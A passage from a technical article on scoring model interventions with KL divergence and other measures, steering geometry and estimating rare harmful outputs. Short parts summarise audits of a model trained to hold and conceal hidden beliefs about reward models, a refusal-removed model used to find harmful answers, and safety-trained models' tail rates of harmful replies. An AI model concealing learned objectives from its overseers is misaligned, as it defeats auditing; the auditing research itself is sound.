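With swapped names, the logit difference and KL identified the same heads, but probability missed head 11.10. "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 threshold for a harmful head. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. Probability then identified neither harmful head, but the logit difference could still identify them.

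With noise, both probability and KL divergence classified head 0.10 as harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour. The head's effect on the logit difference was also negative, but too small to reach the threshold.

Unlike probability, which cannot fall below zero, KL keeps rising as the probability of "Mary" falls. But a search that uses KL can still miss harmful heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of both names instead, with either random names or noise, they found heads 10.7 and 11.10 using the logit difference but neither using KL. The set of helpful heads also changed almost completely, to 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 under both scores. In these experiments, the choice of tokens to corrupt affected the results more than the choice between KL and the logit difference.

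### When KL is the right score

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL for comparing a model's full output when the researcher isn't focusing on one task. KL doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer in advance, so it suits text where many continuations are reasonable.

KL can also help detect when a proposed explanation leaves out harmful components. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 4 to the logit difference and its harmful heads subtract 1, for a total of 3. An explanation that includes all the helpful heads but none of the harmful ones would reach 4, or 133% of the model's performance. KL counts this excess as an error because it penalises deviations in either direction. But an explanation with three-quarters of the helpful effect and none of the harmful heads would reach 3, the same as the full model. KL would then be above zero only if the probabilities of other tokens had changed.

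However, KL also reflects variation the researcher may not care about, such as a change in how likely the model is to continue with a name at all. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since each takes little compute compared with running the model. They think the choice matters most in exploratory work, where researchers give components partial credit. In a final test of whether a proposed set of components is complete, all reasonable scores should agree.

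### Replacing weights and whole layers

Two 2026 papers compare KL with other scores in related experiments that replace parts of the model itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it follow instructions, such as an instruction to write entirely in capitals. They copied weights or activations one component at a time from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model.

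For early components, they measured whether the patch restored an internal direction associated with the instruction. They considered the next token too narrow a test for these components because the model has to follow the instruction throughout a long answer. For later components, they tried both KL from the tuned model's next-token prediction and the similarity between the final hidden state and the instruction's direction. They describe the patterns as qualitatively similar, a weaker claim than that both scores picked the same components. They chose KL for their main results because these components act most directly on the next-token distribution.

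In *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026) started with a small student model distilled from a larger teacher, and replaced the student's layers one by one with blocks of the teacher's layers. This produces models of intermediate size without further training, but their quality depends on the order in which the layers are replaced. With 19 student layers, there are over 500,000 combinations to test.

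KLPatch tries each remaining replacement on 64 text samples and keeps the one with the lowest KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. It then repeats this for the replacements that are left, so 19 layers require only 190 tests. On Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, the resulting order gave higher average accuracy than all 200 random orders tested, and on Qwen3-8B it beat all but one.

They also ran the method with two other scores in place of KL. Cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's last-layer activations did clearly worse. This may be because, like L2 distance between activations, it counts changes that barely affect the prediction. Perplexity on real text did nearly as well as KL on multiple-choice tasks, but was less consistent on tasks where the model had to write an answer. Some agreement between KL and perplexity is expected, as it is between KL and loss change for sparse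 autoencoders. Their correlation was 0.981 across all 64 partly replaced versions of DistilBERT and 0.955 across all 64 of DistilGPT2.

Ranking the layers once, by the KL after replacing each one alone, worked less well than measuring the KL again after every replacement. The benefit of replacing one layer depends on which others have already been replaced, so single-component KL scores aren't additive. Even with repeated measurement, the search can start badly. On Llama-3.2-3B, KLPatch did much worse than replacing the layers in order from first to last, until Kangaslahti and colleagues forced it to start with the first layer.

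### Carrying the Fisher term back to an earlier layer

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to a hidden state, usually at a middle layer. To approximate the resulting KL divergence with the Fisher term, we need to know how the remaining layers transform that vector.

For a small vector $\delta h$, the final hidden state changes by about $J\,\delta h$. The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the layers in between, and its entries are the rates at which each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. If $w_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, its logit changes by $w_t \cdot J\,\delta h$. Taking half the variance of these changes under $p$ gives

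$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J, \qquad H = \sum_t p_t\,(w_t - \bar w)(w_t - \bar w)^\top,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average unembedding vector under $p$. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use this formula to choose steering vectors. Giving every token a weight of $1/V$ in $H$, instead of $p_t$, would turn the right-hand side into the squared centred logit distance divided by $2V$. The two measures therefore lead to different steering vectors, because they disagree on which side effects are costly.

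*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses the same matrix and finds that few directions contribute much to it. The median effective number of directions, calculated from how uneven the matrix's eigenvalues are, was 23 to 47 in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. That is about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and the directions differ from one context to the next. Linear probes, classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, often find directions outside this small group. Restricting the probes to directions within the group improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

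Sensitivity alone doesn't make a direction useful, since the output may change in the wrong way. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the size of the intended change and minimise KL. They measure a concept, such as the past tense, by a direction $\beta$ in the final hidden state. At the earlier layer, the vector that raises this measurement fastest for its length is $g = J^\top\beta$. Among all vectors that raise it by a chosen amount $\rho$, so that $g\cdot\delta h = \rho$, the one with the smallest Fisher term is

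$$\delta h^* = \frac{\rho}{g^\top G^{-1} g}\,G^{-1} g.$$

In practice, they add a small constant to the diagonal of $G$ so that the inverse exists. For larger changes, they take several steps and recalculate along the way. If $G$ were the identity matrix, the best vector would point along $g$.

For example, suppose there are two coordinates and moving along either raises the concept equally, so $g = (1, 1)$, but $G$ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The shortest vector that raises the concept by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL of 0.126 nats. The formula gives (0.99, 0.01), which is longer but has a predicted KL of only 0.005 nats.

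Park and colleagues studied the geometry of the last layer in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). According to Wang and colleagues, Park's group steered in the softmax's "dual coordinates", which are the coordinates of $\bar w$, the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors. A straight path in these coordinates therefore generally differs from a straight path in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues credit this approach with preserving unrelated meaning best at the last layer, and they extend it to earlier layers, where researchers normally steer.

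### Removing the intended change from the score

A successful steering vector has to change the prediction, so a low total KL may just mean that it did nothing. Wang and colleagues compare methods at the same amount of concept change and then measure off-target distortion. They set aside the tokens that express the concept, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one before and after steering, and calculate KL between the two results:

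$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{off}} = \sum_{t \notin C} \tilde p_t\,(\log \tilde p_t - \log \tilde q_t), \qquad \tilde p_t = \frac{p_t}{\sum_{s \notin C} p_s},$$

where $C$ is the set of concept tokens and $\tilde q$ is the rescaled version of $q$.

In the milk example, suppose the aim is to change the vessel, so that "cup" and "glass" are the concept tokens.

| | KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|
| Change A: swaps "cup" and "glass" | 0.208 | 0 |
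| Change B: makes one tail token 100 times as likely | 0.00019 | 0.0019 |
| Change C: doubles the whole tail | 0.037 | 0 |

Off-target KL is zero for change A, as it should be, because A is the intended kind of change. But it is also zero for change C, which doubles the chance of a word that is neither "cup" nor "glass". Rescaling removes any change in the total probability of the other tokens, so an experimenter should report that total separately.

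Rescaling also gives unlikely tokens more weight. The tail starts with a total probability of 0.1, so off-target KL weights B ten times as heavily as ordinary KL does. If the concept tokens had 99.9% of the probability, the factor would be a thousand. A large off-target KL can therefore come from changes that almost never affect the text.

Wang and colleagues prove that their formula also minimises off-target KL, to second order, if the concept is separable from the rest of the prediction. For the past tense, separability would mean that the odds of "ran" against "run" equal the odds of "walked" against "walk", and so on for every pair of verbs. They tested the formula on three verb changes (from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran") in sentences from web text. The table gives the median factor by which each alternative's off-target KL exceeded their method's.

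| Alternative method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, which adds an average difference between contrasting activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ITI, which uses probes on attention heads | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Same method with $G$ replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best alternative in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with the identity matrix is the most informative because it isolates the effect of $G$. On Llama-3-8B, the full method had the lower off-target KL in 70% of cases. The results for the two larger models cover early and middle layers and use an approximation that avoids calculating the whole Jacobian.

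As with sparse autoencoders trained on KL, the test favours a method designed to minimise KL, so an unweighted distance over the off-target tokens would be a useful second check. Verb endings are an unusually easy case because researchers can list the tokens that express them. For a concept such as honesty or refusal, they would have to decide which tokens count as the intended change, and the off-target score would depend on that decision.

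## When changes to unlikely tokens matter

KL and off-target KL give little weight to outputs that the original model almost never produces, and these may include the outputs a researcher most wants to avoid. Most changes to unlikely tokens are probably safe to ignore, but a model that answers billions of questions will produce some unlikely outputs many times.

### Why changes in the tail are often noise

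In the milk example, each tail token appears about once in 500,000 draws, and many systems never sample such tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes top-p truncation and several other methods that exclude them. If a system samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, a token whose probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ usually still can't be sampled.

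A model also can't set each tail probability independently, because its final hidden state has far fewer coordinates than there are logits. If we put Pythia-1B's log-probabilities for many contexts in a table, with one row per context, the table's rank is at most 2,049, because the hidden state contributes 2,048 dimensions and the normaliser contributes one. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. If the true log-probabilities of language vary in more independent ways than this limit allows, the model must get some of them wrong. Training penalises errors on common tokens the most, so the errors are probably mainly in the tail. The small hidden state is also why almost any intervention moves the tail logits a little.

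*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound on such errors to explain why discarding unlikely tokens improves generated text. If a model gives every token at least 99% of its true probability, it can overestimate any one token by at most 0.01, because the other tokens together get at least 99% of their true total. Any token with a predicted probability above 0.01 must therefore be a possible continuation. To guarantee the same for a token with a predicted probability of 2×10⁻⁶, the model could underestimate no token by more than two millionths of its true probability.

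Finlayson and colleagues also built a sampling method that uses the unembedding to identify tokens whose probabilities the bottleneck might have inflated. With GPT-2 XL and settings that allow few tokens, it raised a score for similarity to human text from 87.1 to 89.6, and using more information from the unembedding improved the score further. This suggests that the bottleneck causes some errors. But the method sometimes accepted a token while rejecting a more likely one, so a low probability alone doesn't show that a token is implausible.

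In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) found evidence that the bottleneck matters less than this suggests. Izzo counted which tokens followed about 84,000 contexts in Pythia's training data, then fitted logits of rank 2,560 directly to those counts. These logits matched the counts much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, so the rank limit explains little of the models' error on these contexts. But a trained model has to fit far more contexts, and Izzo measured error by total variation, which barely reflects errors on unlikely tokens.

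The bottleneck may do more harm during training. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two coordinates are enough to give the top token its correct probability to any precision. But the training signal for all the logits has to pass back through the unembedding, which removed 95% to 99% of the signal's norm in five model families. This loss could plausibly cause errors in the tail, although they did not measure those errors.

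Ignoring unlikely tokens can also save memory. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes training a "lens", which translates hidden states into next-token predictions. On GPT-2 Small, training on only the 256 likeliest tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and raised the KL at the final layer from 0.043 to 0.054 nats.

### Rare outputs at scale

Suppose an intervention raises one token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and leaves the other logits unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.000094 nats, about a thousandth of the 0.10 nats that the Gemma SAE's reconstruction produced. In a billion samples from that context, the token's expected count rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

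Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* about benchmarks that models have nearly solved. Scores of 99.9% and 99.999% look almost the same, but a model with the first score fails a hundred times as often.

Rare outputs can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they took few samples, but less safe after 1,000. Another model judged the answers, and wrongly flagging even one harmless answer in 10,000 would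 account for some of the increase with more samples.

An output can also be rare because few inputs produce it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied how often random inputs make a particular token the top choice of small transformers that always output their top token. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and found the true values by running about four billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

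The best methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a distribution that made the target token more likely, then weighted each input that produced the token by its probability under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the usual distribution of a model's activations. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the output.

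To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, they used

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

This has the same form as the bracketed term in Schulman's version of KL, but without the probability weight. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a true probability of 10⁻⁴ scores 94.4. Multiplying that score by the weight, 10⁻⁶, gives the 0.000094 nats in the example above, so the change looks negligible only because of the weight.

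Wu and Hilton argue that outputs this rare matter because a deployed model may process far more inputs than its developers tested, and because inputs that were rare in testing may become common, especially if someone is looking for them.

### Small shifts that reveal what a model learned

Changes to unlikely tokens can also be informative when nobody samples those tokens. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of fine-tuned models with those of their base models on unrelated text. They listed the tokens whose logits had risen most in each context, then counted how often each token appeared across the lists.

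One of their tests used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Colour words appeared for Spanish and multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

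Like log-probability distance, this method ignores how likely each token is. It avoids much of the noise because it records which tokens change and looks for repetition. With the recommended settings, it lists 100 tokens in each of 30,000 contexts. If the logit changes were independent noise, each of Llama's 128,256 tokens would appear about 23 times, so a token that appears thousands of times stands out. Real side effects aren't independent, so some tokens may recur for uninteresting reasons.

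Fine-tuning can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined a Qwen model that had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. They averaged the change in its activations over the first few tokens of ordinary web text and translated the result into tokens. "Cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten. The trait had left a trace in the activations, but this doesn't show that small changes in tail probabilities carried the trait. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed such traces. Kocher and colleagues found that their logit method still worked better than the activation method on mixed data.

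### From single tokens to whole texts

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how a rare token, once sampled, becomes part of the context and can derail the rest of the text. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of sampling such a token from 0.1% to 0.2% at each position. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats per token, but the chance of sampling at least one such token in a 1,000-token text rises from 63% to 86%.

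KL over whole texts adds up these small values. A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the prefix before it. If $P$ and $Q$ are the original and perturbed distributions over texts, and $y_{<i}$ is the prefix before token $i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y_{<i}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,y_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

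KL is averaged over prefixes that the original model would generate. If the intervention makes a previously unlikely continuation likely, KL gives little weight to the token that starts it and to everything that follows.

Suppose the token that rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ begins an unwanted reply, and the KL divergence between the two models over the rest of that reply is 50 nats in either direction. The models agree after every other token. Forward KL weights the 50 nats by the token's probability under the original model, 10⁻⁶, so they add only 0.00005, for a total of 0.00014. Reverse KL weights them by its probability under the perturbed model, 10⁻⁴, so they add 0.005, for a total of 0.0054.

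Many experiments run both models on human-written text, so neither model generates the prefixes. But that text is still likely to lack sequences that become probable only after the intervention.

A low KL per token also gives little protection over a long text. If an unwanted kind of text has a negligible probability at first, raising that probability to $m$ requires a whole-text KL of at least $-\ln(1-m)$, just as for a set of tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token text has a KL of 50 nats, which would allow $m$ to be almost 1. Even 0.0001 nats per token would allow $m$ to reach about 5%.

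### Measuring a named outcome

Researchers who can name the outcome they are worried about can measure it directly. For a set of tokens with total probability $P_S$, the log-odds are $\ln\big(P_S/(1-P_S)\big)$. Two-way KL is the part of KL that compares the total probabilities inside and outside the set. The table compares these measures when a single token's probability rises a hundredfold from each of two starting points, with the other logits unchanged.

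| | From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | From 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count in a billion draws | 1,000 → 100,000 | 0.001 → 0.1 |
| Change in log-odds | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Two-way KL, in nats | 0.000094 | 9.4×10⁻¹¹ |
| Two-way reverse KL, in nats | 0.00036 | 3.6×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Raw log-probability distance | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Log-odds show the rise clearly and require no sampling. But they are the same in both columns, so an experimenter should also report the starting probability. They also don't capture anything outside the named set, such as the same insult in different words.

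For longer outputs, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) sometimes uses the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Computing it takes a single pass through the model, but it can differ greatly from the probability of harmful answers in general. To estimate that overall probability more directly, the researchers had to sample many answers and check each one.

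Two-way KL removes the noise from other tokens, but it still weights each outcome by its probability under the original model, so the rise barely affects it. It is more useful as a measure of how hard the change is to detect. At 0.000094 nats per draw, it takes over 10,000 draws from the original model, on average, to gain one nat of evidence about which model produced them.

Reverse KL over sampled continuations can detect a new path that nobody specified in advance, provided the path appears in the sample. If the perturbed model produces it once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. If it appears once in that sample, the estimate overstates the path's contribution about tenfold.

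Raw log-probability distance also reflects the rise, but changing the probabilities of 50,000 tokens by 2% each produces nearly the same distance, about 4.5. Rounding in bfloat16 alone can produce a larger distance.

### Amplifying the difference

Another approach is to exaggerate the change until the rare output becomes common. For an intervention, this means sampling each token from

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p + \alpha\,(\log q - \log p) - \log Z,$$

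where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The original model is $\alpha = 0$ and the perturbed model is $\alpha = 1$. Larger values push further in the same direction, and each unit of $\alpha$ changes the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount. The token that rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ would have a probability of about 1% at $\alpha = 2$ and 50% at $\alpha = 3$. Too much amplification makes the text incoherent, so Kocher and colleagues warn that some tail changes may never appear in readable samples.

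Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used amplification to estimate failure rates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens, then amplified the fine-tuning change in reverse to make insecure code more common. One amplified batch of 1,024 samples contained 124 failures, while 2,000 samples per model typically contained none without amplification.

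They estimated the original rates from such batches both by importance sampling and by extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate changed with $\alpha$. In 37 of 41 test cases, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the rate they counted directly. All the tests used short pieces of code and versions of one model.

To decide how far to amplify, they split whole-text KL into two parts. One measures the change in how likely a text is to fail, and the other measures changes among the failing texts and among the rest. They use reverse KL, which averages over the amplified model's texts. For six fine-tuned versions of one model, the failure rate followed roughly the same curve against this KL over four orders of magnitude. Whole-text KL can therefore track a rare failure when the change mostly affects that failure. In longer texts, other differences may obscure the failure.

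In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires to identify which harmful requests the original model would ever answer.

A commenter on their post pointed out a weakness. Suppose the original model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe model says only "numbskull". Blending the two models makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so extrapolating gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

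Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem in practice. In one programming task, none of the failing programs from the target model appeared in the amplified batch, and importance sampling's estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate. Extrapolation overestimated the rate by 31% in that task, but in another its estimate was about an eighth of the true rate.

### Rare prompts

Averaging KL over prompts can hide a large change that occurs at only a few of them. Suppose an intervention makes an unwanted reply 50% likely, but only at one prompt in 100,000. KL is 0.69 nats at that prompt, but the average over all prompts is 0.000007 nats. An experimenter who could test enough prompts would find the change by checking a high quantile of the reply's probability, such as the value that only one prompt in 100,000 exceeds.

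Jones and colleagues forecast these quantiles from smaller tests. They measure the probability $p$ that each prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Tests with Claude models used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Because each forecast depends on ten prompts, it can change considerably with the test set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* reports that the method usually predicts too many failures, but can predict too few when the test set misses a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. An intervention that changes the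 model's output only on such prompts would be especially easy to miss.

Searching for extreme prompts step by step can help estimate the probability of rare responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and create variations whose responses are at least as extreme. They repeat this process and multiply the fractions kept to estimate the probability. If each step keeps a tenth of the prompts, six steps reach responses with a probability of one in a million.

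Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 prompts. The method needs only the model's responses, so it also works when logits are unavailable. But the estimated probabilities apply to prompts built from another model's token embeddings, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.
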